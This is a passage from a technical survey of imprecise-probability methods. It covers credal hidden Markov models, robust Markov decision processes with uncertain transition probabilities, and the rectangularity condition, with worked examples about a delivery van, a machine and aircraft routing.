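$$E[I_e(g-\mu)]=P(e)\,\bigl(E[g\mid e]-\mu\bigr),$$

which is positive as long as $\mu$ is below the conditional expectation. The lower conditional expectation is therefore the largest $\mu$ for which $\underline{E}[I_e(g-\mu)]$ is not negative.

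To find the lower probability that the van is in $b$ on night 2, imagine a bet that gains $1-\mu$ if it is there and loses $\mu$ if it is in $a$. The bet counts only if the tracker shows $b$ on both nights. For a given $\mu$, the algorithm works from the ends of the tree to its root:

1. Each reading sends its hidden state the lower and upper probabilities of what the tracker showed. These are 0.1 and 0.2 for garage $a$, and 0.8 and 0.9 for garage $b$.
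2. On night 2, the worst case makes the reading as unlikely as possible where the bet gains and as likely as possible where it loses. The bet is then worth $0.8(1-\mu)$ in $b$ and $-0.2\mu$ in $a$.
3. Night 2 sends night 1 the lower expectation of these values for each garage the van could have come from. The worst case uses $p=0.6$ and $q=0.1$, which gives $0.48-0.56\mu$ for $a$ and $0.08-0.26\mu$ for $b$.
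4. Night 1 multiplies a positive value by the lower probability of its own reading and a negative value by the upper probability. It then averages the two results, because the van is equally likely to start in either garage.

| $\mu$ | Message if the van was in $a$ | Message if the van was in $b$ | Lower expectation of the bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.300 | 0.312 | 0.002 | 0.0164 |
| 0.400 | 0.256 | −0.024 | 0.0020 |
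| 0.414 | 0.248 | −0.028 | 0.0000 |
| 0.500 | 0.200 | −0.050 | −0.0125 |

The lower expectation crosses zero at about 0.414, so this is the lower probability that the van is in $b$ on night 2. The same calculation for garage $a$ gives a lower probability of 0.10, so the upper probability for $b$ is 0.90.

As $\mu$ increases, the lower expectation changes continuously and never rises, so the algorithm can repeatedly halve the range that contains the crossing. About 20 halvings give a probability to six decimal places. In each pass, the algorithm solves one small optimisation problem at every node for each value of the node's parent and passes the results up to the parent, so the time grows linearly with the number of nodes. Only the messages on the path from the target to the root depend on $\mu$, so the algorithm can compute the others once and reuse them. If the value of a variable on that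 path is known, the algorithm can ignore everything above it.

If the lower probability of the evidence is zero, the lower expectation is zero for a range of $\mu$. Taking the largest $\mu$ in the range amounts to updating every distribution that gives the evidence positive probability and ignoring the others.

We can optimise separately at each node for each value of its parent because irrelevance lets the choices further down the tree depend on that value. Under the strong extension, the tracker must have the same error rates on night 2 whether the van came from $a$ or from $b$, so the separate worst cases may conflict. Such conflicts make exact inference NP-hard even in trees.

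A similar method exists for systems that can change at any moment. In *Efficient Computation of Updated Lower Expectations for Imprecise Continuous-Time Hidden Markov Chains*, Krak, De Bock and Siebes give a polynomial-time algorithm for computing bounds on the hidden state at any time from discrete or continuous observations.

### How much wider the bounds are

An obvious objection to epistemic irrelevance is that it is too weak. It allows a tracker's accuracy to depend on where the van was the previous night, which is true of few trackers, so the resulting bounds may be needlessly wide.

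In a hidden Markov model, the objection does not apply to questions about the present or the future. Under the strong extension, the chance that the van is in $b$ on night 2 also lies between 0.41 and 0.90. Mauá and colleagues proved that the two assumptions always give the same bounds for the last hidden state in the chain. The bounds agree for the same reason that the dispatcher's log was useless for a target on a single future night.

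Irrelevance and the strong extension give different intervals for questions about the past. The chance that the van was in $b$ on night 1 lies between 0.45 and 0.89 under irrelevance, and between 0.47 and 0.88 under the strong extension. The gap is small here, but it can be large in longer chains. De Cooman and colleagues generated random chains of 5 to 100 two-valued variables, observed only the last variable and asked about the first. The intervals under irrelevance were wider by about 0.3 on average, a serious loss of precision given that a probability interval can be at most 1 wide. For chains with more than ten variables, the gap did not depend on length. They found a similar gap in short chains of three-valued variables.

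They defend irrelevance on the grounds that it assumes less. The strong extension makes sense if one true Bayesian network exists and the modeller does not know its numbers. But an expert's opinion may be vague without any exact network behind it, and then the strong extension adds information that the expert never gave. The strong extension's narrower bounds could also be wrong for physical reasons, for example if a tracker's battery runs down on long journeys, so that its accuracy depends on where the van has been. But for a tracker with constant, unknown error rates, even the strong extension is too cautious, because it lets the rates change from night to night.

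Speed is the other argument for irrelevance. The table shows the cost of exact bounds as Mauá and colleagues summarised it in 2014.

| Model | Strong extension | Epistemic irrelevance |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden Markov model, last state | polynomial | polynomial |
| Hidden Markov model, any state | unknown | polynomial |
| Tree with evidence | NP-hard | polynomial |
| Polytree, two values per variable | polynomial, by 2U | unknown |
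| Polytree, three values per variable | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Any graph | NP^PP-hard | NP^PP-hard |

The advantage therefore holds only for trees, and it matters less for hidden Markov models than for other trees. Mauá, Antonucci and de Campos (2015) developed efficient algorithms for these models under the strong extension, which predict future states or observations, bound the probability of the observations and find their most probable explanation. In their experiments on real data, the imprecise models gave more reliable answers than precise ones with little extra computation. Irrelevance is most useful for questions about earlier states in large trees whose variables have more than two values. Its bounds always contain those of the strong extension, so someone who prefers the strong extension can still use them as outer bounds, though they may be loose.

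### Sequences that no other sequence beats

The manager may want the van's whole route instead of its location on one night. The Viterbi algorithm of 1967 finds the most probable sequence of hidden states when the probabilities are exact, but different distributions in a credal set may favour different sequences. In *An Efficient Algorithm for Estimating State Sequences in Imprecise Hidden Markov Models*, De Bock and de Cooman (2014) rank one sequence above another if it is more probable under every distribution in the updated credal set. Their algorithm, EstiHMM, returns all the *maximal* sequences, which are those that have no other sequence ranked above them.

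The van has four possible routes. The table gives the lower and upper probabilities of each route together with the two readings of $b$.

| Night 1, night 2 | Lower probability | Upper probability |
|---|---|---|
| $a$, $a$ | 0.0005 | 0.008 |
| $a$, $b$ | 0.024 | 0.081 |
| $b$, $a$ | 0.024 | 0.081 |
| $b$, $b$ | 0.032 | 0.162 |

Staying in $b$ beats staying in $a$, because 0.032 is larger than 0.008. None of the three routes other than staying in $a$ beats another. The two routes that start in $b$ must be compared under the same $q$, and which one wins depends on $q$. EstiHMM therefore returns all three. If every interval is replaced by its midpoint, the Viterbi algorithm returns only $b$, $b$, and does not show that a different route would win under other permitted numbers.

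The number of sequences grows exponentially with the length of the chain, so EstiHMM uses a version of Bellman's principle of optimality to avoid comparing them all. If a sequence is maximal, the part after its first state must also be maximal given that first state, provided the relevant lower probabilities are positive. The algorithm can therefore start at the end of the chain, put each possible state in front of the remaining sequences and discard those that another sequence beats. To test a candidate against sequences that start in a different state, it needs only the strongest sequence for each starting state. The test then reduces to comparing the candidate's upper probability with a threshold.

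The running time is at worst quadratic in the length of the chain and cubic in the number of states, and roughly linear in the number of maximal sequences. That number can be very large. More imprecise models have more maximal sequences, and if the lower probability of the observations is zero, every sequence is maximal. With little imprecision, there can be few. In one test, on a chain of length 100 whose exact local models were mixed with 2% of complete ignorance, the algorithm found all five maximal sequences in 0.2 seconds.

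De Bock and de Cooman also considered choosing the sequence with the highest lower probability, or every sequence that is most probable under at least one distribution. Both are much harder to compute, but the resulting sequences are always maximal, so EstiHMM's output can serve as a shortlist for either.

### Reading corrupted text

De Bock and de Cooman applied EstiHMM to optical character recognition, where the hidden states are the letters of a text and the observations are a scanner's readings of them. The algorithm typically returned several sequences only when the exact model's answer was sensitive to the choice of prior, and in those cases the set it returned was more likely to contain the correct sequence.

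In a 2010 experiment, De Cooman and colleagues reported detailed figures for a related task, recognising one letter at a time. They artificially corrupted the text of the first two cantos of Dante's *Divine Comedy*. They then estimated the credal sets with the imprecise Dirichlet model and compared the results with those of an exact hidden Markov model on 7,743 letters.

| | Letters | Exact model correct | Imprecise model correct |
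|---|---|---|---|
| Imprecise model returns one letter | 7,369 | 95.4% | 95.4% |
| Imprecise model returns several | 374 | 65.0% | 93.6% |

In the second row, the imprecise model counts as correct if its set contains the true letter. The sets held about three of the 21 possible letters on average, so part of the improvement comes from having three guesses instead of one. The exact model's fall from 95.4% to 65.0% is stronger evidence, because it shows the imprecise model identified the letters where a single answer was unreliable. A person could then check 374 letters instead of all 7,743.

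### Cheaper bounds from belief functions

When exact bounds take too much computation, we can also simplify the credal sets. Sangalli, Krak and De Campos (2025), in *Towards conservative inference in credal networks using belief functions*, replace them with *belief functions*, which assign probability to sets of states as well as to single states. If the van is in $a$ tonight, it will be in $b$ tomorrow with probability between 0.6 and 0.9. A belief function represents this by assigning 0.6 to $b$, 0.1 to $a$ and the remaining 0.3 to the set containing both.

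For the night after, the exact lower bound on the chance of $b$ places the uncommitted 0.3 in the worse garage, where the chance of being in $b$ next is 0.1. The belief function multiplies the lower chances from the two garages instead:

$$0.1\times0.6+0.6\times0.1+0.3\times(0.6\times0.1)=0.138.$$

The exact lower bound is 0.15. A similar formula gives an upper bound of 0.612, while the exact upper bound is 0.60. The new interval contains the exact one and is about 5% wider.

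Sangalli and colleagues prove that the bounds always contain the exact ones if the belief functions have a certain standard form. For a chain of $k$ variables with $n$ states each, the calculation takes time proportional to $kn^3$. With three or more states, some probability intervals do not match any belief function of this form, and the method has to widen them before continuing.

In tests on random chains, the intervals after one step were on average 19% wider than the exact ones with two states, 49% wider with five and 60% wider with eight. Using linear programming to choose a separate belief function for each bound reduced the excess width to 30% with five states and 32% with eight. The errors also build up along a chain, and the intervals eventually became about 40% wider than the exact ones with two states and about twice as wide with five.

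These chains had no observations, and their exact bounds take little computation, which made the comparison possible. The method would be more useful in networks where exact inference is infeasible, but nobody has yet shown that its bounds stay tight there. Sangalli and colleagues conclude that the intervals are often too wide for practical use, except with two-valued variables or separately chosen belief functions.

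## The 1973 decision process with uncertain transitions

The van's manager could only predict where the van would be. The operator of a machine also influences what happens next, so an unknown probability can change which action is best.

Suppose a working machine can run hard or gently. A period of running hard earns 10, and the machine then breaks with a probability $p$ between 0.1 and 0.4. A period of running gently earns 8.5 and breaks the machine with probability 0.1. A broken machine earns nothing for one period, during which a mechanic repairs it. The discount factor is 0.9, so a broken machine is worth 0.9 times as much as a working one. If the operator always takes the action with reward $r$ and breakdown probability $p$, the value $V$ of a working machine satisfies

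$$V=r+0.9\,\bigl[(1-p)V+p\times0.9V\bigr],\qquad\text{so}\qquad V=\frac{r}{0.1+0.09p}.$$

Running gently is worth 78.0. Running hard is worth 91.7 if $p=0.1$ and 73.5 if $p=0.4$, and is the better choice when $p$ is below about 0.31. The interval for $p$ contains this threshold, so the interval alone does not determine which option the operator should choose.

### Silver's opponent

Silver wrote the 1963 report at MIT under Ronald Howard, whose 1960 book had presented policy iteration for processes with known probabilities. In the report, an "opponent (or nature)" picks the transition matrix and cannot change it afterwards. In one of Silver's examples, a player pays 3.60 per period to watch a mouse move between two cages and receives a reward for each move. The mouse is one of two that look alike, and the average reward per period is 4.67 with the first and 3.11 with the second. A player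 who gives the first mouse a probability of 0.8 expects 4.36 per period and should accept the game, but a player who considers only the worst case should refuse, because with the second mouse the player loses 0.49 per period.

Silver did not use the worst-case rule. The report describes an opponent who can switch matrices as the next step towards game theory, but describes the mathematics as too difficult for results to be "imminent". It also leaves policy iteration with uncertain transitions as an open problem.

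### Policy iteration for the worst and best cases

Satia took up both problems in a 1968 thesis. The 1973 article with Lave covers a game-theoretic formulation, in which the transition probabilities may take any values in given sets, and a Bayesian one. In one version of the game-theoretic formulation, the goal is a *max-min* policy, which has the highest guaranteed value. In the other, it is a *max-max* policy, which has the highest value under the most favorable permitted probabilities.

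Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, describes how Satia and Lave evaluated a policy in the max-min case. Adding the step that improves the policy gives the following algorithm:

1. Choose a policy and any permitted probabilities.
2. Solve the linear equations for the value of each state.
3. For the policy's action in each state, find the permitted probabilities that give the lowest expected value. If they improve on nature's current choice, adopt them and return to step 2.
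4. In each state, compare the actions by their worst-case value over one period, followed by the values just found. Switch wherever another action is better, and return to step 2. If no action changes, stop.

For the machine, a run that starts with hard running and $p=0.1$ goes as follows.

| Policy | $p$ | Working machine | Broken machine | Next change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 0.1 | 91.7 | 82.6 | Nature raises $p$ to 0.4 |
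| Hard | 0.4 | 73.5 | 66.2 | Operator switches to gentle |
| Gentle | 0.1 | 78.0 | 70.2 | None |

With the values in the second row, one period of gentle running is worth $8.5+0.9\,(0.9\times73.5+0.1\times66.2)=74.0$, more than 73.5, so the operator switches to gentle running. With the values in the third row, one period of hard running is worth 77.4 in the worst case, less than 78.0, so the algorithm stops.

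Iyengar objects that Satia and Lave did not show that the loop between steps 2 and 3 ends. It does end if each set has finitely many vertices. In that case the loop is policy iteration with nature as the player, as it is for hitting times, and no combination of vertices can recur.

The max-max case replaces the lowest expected values with the highest. Starting from gentle running, one period of hard running at $p=0.1$ is worth 79.5, so the operator switches and the value rises to 91.7. This is an ordinary decision process in which the operator chooses both the action and the probabilities. The max-min case is a game in which nature opposes the operator. *Convergence of Fast Policy Iteration in Markov Games and Robust MDPs* (2025) identifies its policy iteration with the Hoffman-Karp algorithm for such games, which must solve nature's whole problem each time the operator's policy changes.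 The same paper reports that most attempts to find a faster method with guaranteed convergence have failed.

Satia and Lave assumed that the transition probabilities do not change over time. Iyengar proved that, for a policy with one fixed rule for each state, the worst-case value is the same if nature may change the probabilities at every step. The proof requires rectangularity, the condition that nature can choose the probabilities for each state and action separately.

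### Bounds for the Bayesian search

In the Bayesian formulation, the operator has a prior distribution over the unknown probabilities and updates it as the machine runs. Suppose $p$ is fixed and equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.4. Running hard forever is worth 82.6 on average. Switching permanently to gentle running after the fourth breakdown is worth slightly more, 83.0, because four breakdowns usually come much sooner if $p=0.4$. No policy can be worth more than 84.9, the average for an operator who knows $p$ from the start.

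The best policy may depend on the whole record of runs and breakdowns, and the number of possible records grows with every period. Satia and Lave's algorithm searches the policies by *implicit enumeration*, using the max-min and max-max values as bounds to rule out groups of policies without evaluating each one. Whatever the record so far, a working machine is worth at least 78.0, because gentle running yields at least that much under every permitted $p$ and therefore under any average over them. It is worth at most 91.7, because no policy does better under any permitted $p$.

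A search can therefore stop at any record and use these two numbers as bounds for all later periods. It can drop an action whose upper bound is below another's lower bound. The gap between the two numbers is 13.8, but discounting shrinks its effect to less than 1 for a record 25 periods ahead. There can still be a very large number of records within those 25 periods.

### Sets described by inequalities

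A single interval describes the machine's uncertainty, but an action with several possible outcomes needs a more flexible description. *Markov Decision Processes with Imprecise Transition Probabilities* (White and Eldeib, 1994) uses a finite list of linear inequalities to constrain the transition probabilities for each state and action. The inequalities can express statistical confidence limits and verbal statements such as "a breakdown is no more likely than a minor fault".

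Verbal statements of this kind can change the decision. Suppose running hard can also cause a minor fault, which costs nothing. An engineer judges that a breakdown is no more likely than a minor fault, and that one or the other happens at most half the time. Together, these judgements limit $p$ to at most 0.25, although neither is about breakdowns alone. Running hard is then worth at least 81.6 and replaces gentle running as the max-min policy.

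White and Eldeib gave three methods for finding a max-min policy. The simplest, successive approximation, repeatedly applies the worst-case Bellman recursion, solving a linear program to find each worst case. Starting from zero, the value of a working machine after each of the first four passes is 10, 16.6, 22.8 and 28.3, still far from the limit of 78.0.

Bounds on the remaining error allow the calculation to stop early. The fourth pass raises the value of a working machine by 5.521 and that of a broken one by 5.540. Adding a constant to all future values adds 0.9 times that constant to present values, in the worst case as well as under exact probabilities. The later passes therefore add between $9\times5.521$ and $9\times5.540$ in total, since $0.9+0.9^2+\dots=9$. This puts the final value between 77.97 and 78.14. White and Eldeib's own bounds are at least as tight as those available at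 the time for exact probabilities.

Their second method is *modified policy iteration*, which holds the operator's policy fixed for a few passes instead of evaluating it exactly. *Robust Modified Policy Iteration* (2013) proved convergence for a general algorithm that includes successive approximation and full policy iteration as special cases. One version solves each worst-case problem only to within a chosen tolerance.

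The third method, *reward revision*, uses a process with simpler transitions and repeatedly adjusts its rewards until its values match those of the original. For example, a machine that never breaks and earns 7.80 per period has the same value as one that earns 8.50 when run gently but can break. The difference of 0.70 is the expected discounted cost of a breakdown.

Iyengar criticises the 1973 and 1994 articles for taking the sets as given without explaining how to construct them. In *Bounded-parameter Markov decision processes* (2000), Robert Givan, Sonia Leach and Thomas Dean studied a special case that is easier to solve, in which each transition probability and each reward lies in a given interval. Such intervals can arise when a modeller merges similar states.

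### Keeping every undominated policy

All these methods return a policy for the worst case or the best case. Harmanec (1999) argued in *A generalization of the concept of Markov decision process to imprecise probabilities* that this ignores the possibility of indecision. Under Harmanec's rule, one policy is better than another only if its lower value exceeds the other's upper value. For the machine, running hard is worth between 73.5 and 91.7 and running gently is worth 78.0, so neither is better and the rule keeps both.

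Harmanec's algorithm works backwards from a final period and keeps every policy that no other policy beats in any state at any stage. In an example with two states, two actions and two decisions, 5 of the 16 policies remain. One of the five has the highest lower value and the highest upper value in every state at both stages, so it is optimal under both max-min and max-max. The others remain because they could do better under some of the permitted probabilities. In one state, for instance, the first action leads to the better final state with a probability between 0.05 and 0.15, and the second with a probability between 0 and 0.1, so the second action is better if the true probabilities are 0.05 and 0.1.

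The rule can also keep policies that are certainly worse. Suppose two customers offer 8.5 and 8.4 per period for gentle running, and the breakdown probability is the same unknown number between 0.1 and 0.2 for both. The first contract is worth between 72.0 and 78.0 and the second between 71.2 and 77.1. These ranges overlap, so Harmanec's rule keeps the second contract, even though that contract pays less whatever the breakdown probability is. Peter Walley's stricter test, which computes the lower expectation of the difference between two options, would reject the second contract. Harmanec considered that test but was not convinced it suited the problem, and it would have required a separate calculation for every pair of actions.

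Troffaes (2004), in *Learning and Optimal Control of Imprecise Markov Decision Processes by Dynamic Programming*, raised a different objection. Working backwards relies on Bellman's principle of optimality, which can fail when policies are compared by intervals. Suppose the first period brings an unknown reward between 0 and 10, and the operator then chooses between a certain 5 and a certain 6. From the start, the totals range from 5 to 15 and from 6 to 16, so neither policy dominates the other. A backward algorithm still discards the 5, so it does not return every policy that is undominated from the start. Few operators would want the discarded policy, which suggests that the comparison is at fault rather than the algorithm. Harmanec had seen that judging policies only from the start admits inferior ones, and therefore required a policy to be undominated at every stage.

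Troffaes solves this by separating out the unknown quantities that the actions cannot influence. One policy is then better than another only if it does better for every possible value of those quantities. This criterion rules out the lower-paying contract. Troffaes proved that Bellman's principle holds when all the imprecision lies in such quantities and every transition has a positive lower probability.

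The new rule also allows learning. In Troffaes's application, the imprecise Dirichlet model updates the transition probabilities, and the unaffected quantities describe what the decision-maker believed beforehand. Suppose the machine has broken 10 times in 50 periods of hard running. With $\sigma=2$, the model's bounds on $p$ are 0.19 and 0.23, both below 0.31, so the indecision disappears. But the best action may depend on the whole history, so the computation grows exponentially with the number of periods and is feasible only for small systems.

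Keeping all undominated policies takes a lot of storage even without learning. Harmanec warned that the number of partial policies to store may become unmanageable, and called this an important problem for later research.

### The price of caution

The usual objection to maximin is that it lets one unfavourable possibility determine the choice. Running gently yields 13.8 less than running hard if $p=0.1$ and 4.5 more if $p=0.4$, and running hard is better over 71% of the interval. Maximin also discourages the operator from learning. Running gently reveals nothing about $p$, and a max-min operator will not try running hard even if $p$ is certain to stay fixed, because every such trial lowers the value if $p=0.4$. An operator who runs hard until the first breakdown and gently from then on gets 85.9 if $p=0.1$ and 76.7 if $p=0.4$. Compared with always running gently, this policy lowers the guaranteed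 value by only 1.3 and raises the value by 7.9 if $p=0.1$.

One reply is that the modeller chose the set. Someone who finds a breakdown probability of 0.4 implausible can lower the limit to 0.3, and running hard then becomes the max-min policy, with a guaranteed value of 78.7. But the decision now depends on whether the limit is above or below 0.31, and the data may not justify that much precision. The max-min criterion is easier to defend if wear or changing loads can alter $p$ from one period to the next, because a good record is then weaker evidence about the future. It also suits an operator who has promised a minimum output and would face a heavy penalty for falling short.

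Keeping all undominated policies avoids unwarranted caution, but the operator still has to choose one of them to run the machine. The maximin policy always passes Harmanec's test, since no other policy has a higher worst-case value. The operator could therefore use maximin to choose among the undominated policies, but would then be exactly as cautious as if they had used maximin from the start.

*Percentile optimization for Markov decision processes with parameter uncertainty* (2010) offers a compromise between the optimistic and pessimistic rules. It ranks policies by the return they achieve with a chosen probability, such as 90%. If every $p$ in the interval is equally likely, running hard is worth at least 75.0 with probability 90% and at least 81.6 with probability 50%. The criterion therefore favors running the machine gently at the 90% level and hard at the 50% level. But it requires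 a probability distribution over $p$, and an operator with good grounds for one could use the Bayesian formulation instead.

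## Robust dynamic programming and the rectangularity condition

The worst-case methods of the 1970s and 1990s left two questions open: where the sets of probabilities should come from, and when the worst-case recursion really gives the value of the best policy. Iyengar and, separately, Nilim and El Ghaoui, in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, answered both in the early 2000s, and journal versions of their work followed in 2005. Let $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$ be the set of permitted distributions over the next state after action $a$ in state $s$. Their *robust Bellman equation* is

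$$V(s)=\max_a\ \min_{p\in\mathcal{P}(s,a)}\ \sum_{s'}p(s')\,\bigl[r(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s')\bigr].$$

The max-min values of the machine that can run hard or gently, 78.0 when working and 70.2 when broken, satisfy this equation.

The equation assumes *rectangularity*, which means that nature can choose transition probabilities separately for each state and action. Iyengar took the term from the economists Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider. Suppose the chance of a breakdown is between 0.1 and 0.4 for hard running and between 0.05 and 0.15 for gentle running. A rectangular set contains every pair of values from these ranges, and the pairs fill a rectangle on a graph. If we also knew that hard running was exactly three times as risky as gentle running, the possible pairs would form only a line segment inside the rectangle, so the set would not be rectangular.

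### From one-step problems to an optimal policy

The right-hand side of the equation turns any guess at the values into a new guess. Suppose two guesses differ by at most $\delta$ in every state. For a single action and a single distribution, the new values differ by at most $\gamma\delta$, because the expectation averages the differences and the discount factor shrinks them. Neither taking the minimum over distributions nor taking the maximum over actions can increase the largest difference. The right-hand side is therefore a *contraction*, meaning that each application multiplies the largest difference between two guesses by at most $\gamma$. So the equation has exactly one solution $V^*$, and repeated substitution converges to it from any starting guess.

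Nothing so far requires rectangularity. The condition matters for the next claim, that $V^*$ is the most any policy can guarantee.

A policy that takes an action attaining the maximum in each state guarantees $V^*$. Whatever permitted distribution nature uses, the expected reward for one period plus $\gamma$ times the expected value of $V^*$ in the next state is at least $V^*$ in the current state. Applying this $n$ times shows that the expected discounted reward over the first $n$ periods falls short of $V^*$ by at most a term proportional to $\gamma^n$, which tends to zero as $n$ grows. The policy is stationary and deterministic, but the guarantee holds even if nature changes its choice at every step or reacts to the whole history.

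No policy can guarantee more than $V^*$. Under rectangularity, nature can choose a distribution that attains the minimum for every state and action at once. The same argument with the inequalities reversed shows that every policy, including those that remember the past or randomise, achieves at most $V^*$ against this choice.

Since each side has a fixed plan that secures $V^*$, the value is the same whichever side commits first. Nilim and El Ghaoui call this perfect duality. Iyengar criticised an early report of theirs for using the recursion without proving that it gives the robust value, and they gave a duality-based proof in a longer report in 2004.

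### Finding the worst distribution

Each step of the recursion involves finding the distribution in a set that gives the lowest expected value. Suppose a more elaborate machine is run hard for 60 periods and ends 30 of them in good order, 12 worn, 12 faulty and 6 broken. These conditions have values of 80, 75, 70 and 60. The observed frequencies give an expected value of 75, and the table shows the lowest expected value in each of four sets of distributions around those frequencies.

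| Permitted distributions | Good | Worn | Faulty | Broken | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed frequencies only | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 75.0 |
| Each probability changes by at most 0.1 ($L_\infty$) | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 72.5 |
| Absolute changes add up to at most 0.2 ($L_1$) | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 73.0 |
| Squared changes add up to at most 0.01 ($L_2$) | 0.44 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.18 | 73.5 |
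| Relative entropy at most 0.065 | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 72.6 |

An $L_\infty$ set gives each probability an interval, and sorting is enough to find the worst case. The algorithm that Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) describe in *Strongly Polynomial Time Complexity of Policy Iteration for $L_{\infty}$ Robust MDPs* ranks the next states by value and moves probability from the best to the worst until one of them reaches its limit. It then replaces that state with the next in line and continues until the two ends meet. Here it moves 0.1 from good to broken and then 0.1 from worn to faulty. With $n$ possible next states, this takes time proportional to $n\log n$, mostly for the sorting, without listing the vertices of the set. Iyengar showed that an $L_1$ set also needs only a sort. Any probability moved counts twice, once where it leaves and once where it arrives, so nature can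 move 0.1 in total and moves all of it from good to broken.

Intervals are simple, but Nilim and El Ghaoui argue that they can describe statistical error badly and lead to very cautious policies. Relative entropy has a closer link to data. For a distribution $p$ and observed frequencies $q$, it is

$$D(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_s p(s)\log\frac{p(s)}{q(s)},$$

which is 0 when the two agree and grows as they diverge. If $N$ records come from a fixed distribution $p$, then $2N\,D(p\,\|\,q)$ approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom fewer than the number of outcomes. For four outcomes, its 95% point is 7.81, and dividing by 120 gives the radius of 0.065 in the table. Iyengar uses this calculation to build sets with any desired level of confidence. Ten times as many records in the same proportions would raise the worst case from 72.6 to 74.3.

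The set has a curved boundary, so nature has infinitely many extreme points to choose from. Lagrange's method reduces the search to one number. Attach a price $\theta>0$ to relative entropy and minimise $\sum_s p(s)v(s)+\theta\,[D(p\,\|\,q)-t]$, where $v(s)$ is the value of state $s$ and $t$ is the radius. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$p(s)=\frac{q(s)\,e^{-v(s)/\theta}}{\sum_{u}q(u)\,e^{-v(u)/\theta}},$$

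so the worst distribution tilts the observed frequencies towards states with low values. Substituting it back leaves a problem in $\theta$ alone:

$$\min_{D(p\|q)\le t}\sum_s p(s)v(s)=\max_{\theta>0}\Bigl\{-\theta t-\theta\log\sum_s q(s)\,e^{-v(s)/\theta}\Bigr\}.$$

The expression in braces has a single peak, which bisection can find by repeatedly halving an interval. Here the peak is at $\theta\approx19.6$. Nilim and El Ghaoui also treat likelihood regions, where $p$ and $q$ are swapped in the relative entropy. That problem also reduces to one variable and can be solved by bisection. In both cases robustness multiplies the running time of ordinary dynamic programming by only a logarithmic factor.

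Iyengar's timings varied more than that bound suggests. The tests used approximations to relative-entropy sets and random problems with ten actions per state. With 500 states, robust value iteration needed about as many passes as ordinary value iteration and took 8 to 9 seconds instead of 5. With 2,000 states, it took 650 seconds instead of 136. Iyengar called these results preliminary and said the programs still needed optimising. In a separate test on deciding when to stop a random process, robust policies at the 95% confidence level earned about 15% less than ordinary ones if the estimated probabilities were correct, but more than 2.5 times as much in the worst case. The policies seemed to differ in only a few critical states.

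### Routing an aircraft around a storm

Nilim, El Ghaoui and Duong, in *Robust Dynamic Routing of Aircraft under Uncertainty*, applied the method to a flight with a possible storm in its path. Air traffic controllers at the time treated a predicted storm zone as closed, although 75% of predicted storms were false alarms and the forecasts predicted only 28% of the storms that occurred.

In the simulation, an aircraft flies 360 nautical miles at 480 knots. A possible storm zone lies 160 miles ahead. It is 8 miles deep and stretches 192 miles to either side of the direct route. Weather reports arrive every 15 minutes, and the pilot knows for certain whether any zone within 15 minutes' flight is clear. The aircraft can therefore set off on a fairly direct course and turn aside later if the storm persists. The data consist of 100 quarter-hours with a storm, 80 of which were followed by another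 with a storm, and 100 without a storm, 25 of which were followed by one with a storm. The robust version lets nature choose the transition probabilities from a likelihood region around these frequencies.

Flying around the zone lengthened the flight by 51.5%. An ordinary decision process, which treated the frequencies as exact, reduced the expected delay to 8.02% when they were exact. When the probabilities contained errors, its delay rose to at least 25.1%, and the robust policy had "almost 10% less delay". This probably means percentage points, since the paper's other comparisons use them. The robust calculation took 8.32 seconds and the ordinary one took 3.83.

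The comparison appears to use the worst probabilities in the region, and the robust policy is optimised for that case, so it was bound to do best. The size of the gain is more informative, but it comes from one invented storm. Real airspace often has several storms, and each additional one doubles the number of weather states. Nilim and colleagues put the practical limit at around ten storms.

### One unknown number in two places

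A bag contains red and white balls, and the share $p$ of red balls is between 0.2 and 0.8. A player draws a ball, puts it back, draws again, and wins if the first ball is red and the second is white. The chance of winning is $p(1-p)$, which is lowest at either end of the interval, where it equals $0.2\times0.8=0.16$.

As a decision process, the game has one state for each draw. The robust Bellman equation takes the worst case in each state separately, so it uses $p=0.2$ for the first draw and $p=0.8$ for the second. This gives $0.2\times0.2=0.04$, a quarter of the true worst case of $0.16$. The result is a valid lower bound but can lead to a bad decision. Offered a lottery ticket that wins the same prize with probability $0.1$, a player using the equation would choose the ticket over the bag, although the bag guarantees a probability of at least $0.16$.

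The error compounds when the player must win this game five times in a row with the same bag. The guaranteed chance is $0.16^5$, but the separate choices give $0.04^5$, which is 1,024 times smaller. Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular $L_p$ Robust Markov Decision Processes*, make a related point about geometry. If the errors in many states share one budget, the permitted set resembles a ball, and the smallest rectangular set around it resembles a cube. In ten dimensions a ball fills about 0.25% of its cube. The rest of the cube consists of cases in which many estimates are badly wrong at once. Volume is only a rough guide to the harm, though, because a much larger set need not have a much lower worst-case value.

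### A fixed or a changing adversary

The answer would be 0.04 if somebody could refill the bag between draws. So when two states share an unknown number, it matters a great deal whether nature must keep to one choice. Under rectangularity, this makes no difference for infinite-horizon discounted rewards. In the proof above, nature does best by using the same distribution each time a given state and action recur, so an adversary that must keep to one choice can lower the reward as much as one that can change it. *Rectangularity and duality of distributionally robust Markov Decision Processes* (Li and Shapiro, 2023) studies this connection as one between static and game formulations.

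With a deadline, the two can differ even in a rectangular model, as they did for the van's chance of being in garage $b$ after two nights. Nilim and El Ghaoui prove that the difference shrinks at the rate $\gamma^N$ as the number of periods $N$ grows. It shrinks because both values approach the same limit and discounting leaves little weight on what happens after period $N$. For the machine, whose rewards never exceed 10, the difference is at most $100\times0.9^N$, or about 0.5 after 50 periods.

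Statistical confidence regions assume that the true probabilities stay fixed, but the problem with a fixed adversary is hard to solve directly. Nilim and El Ghaoui build their sets assuming fixed probabilities, then solve the problem with an adversary that can change them over time. By the result above, this gives a safe bound on the value of the fixed-adversary problem over a finite horizon and its exact value over an infinite one.

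Iyengar remarks that a stationary policy is not optimal against a fixed adversary and recommends a policy that learns. For the worst-case criterion, his claim conflicts with Nilim and El Ghaoui's theorem. If the probability that running the machine hard breaks it is 0.4 every time, no policy, even one that learns, earns more than 78.0. The remark makes better sense for a criterion such as regret, which compares the operator's return with that of someone who knew the probability.

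### When actions or states share an unknown

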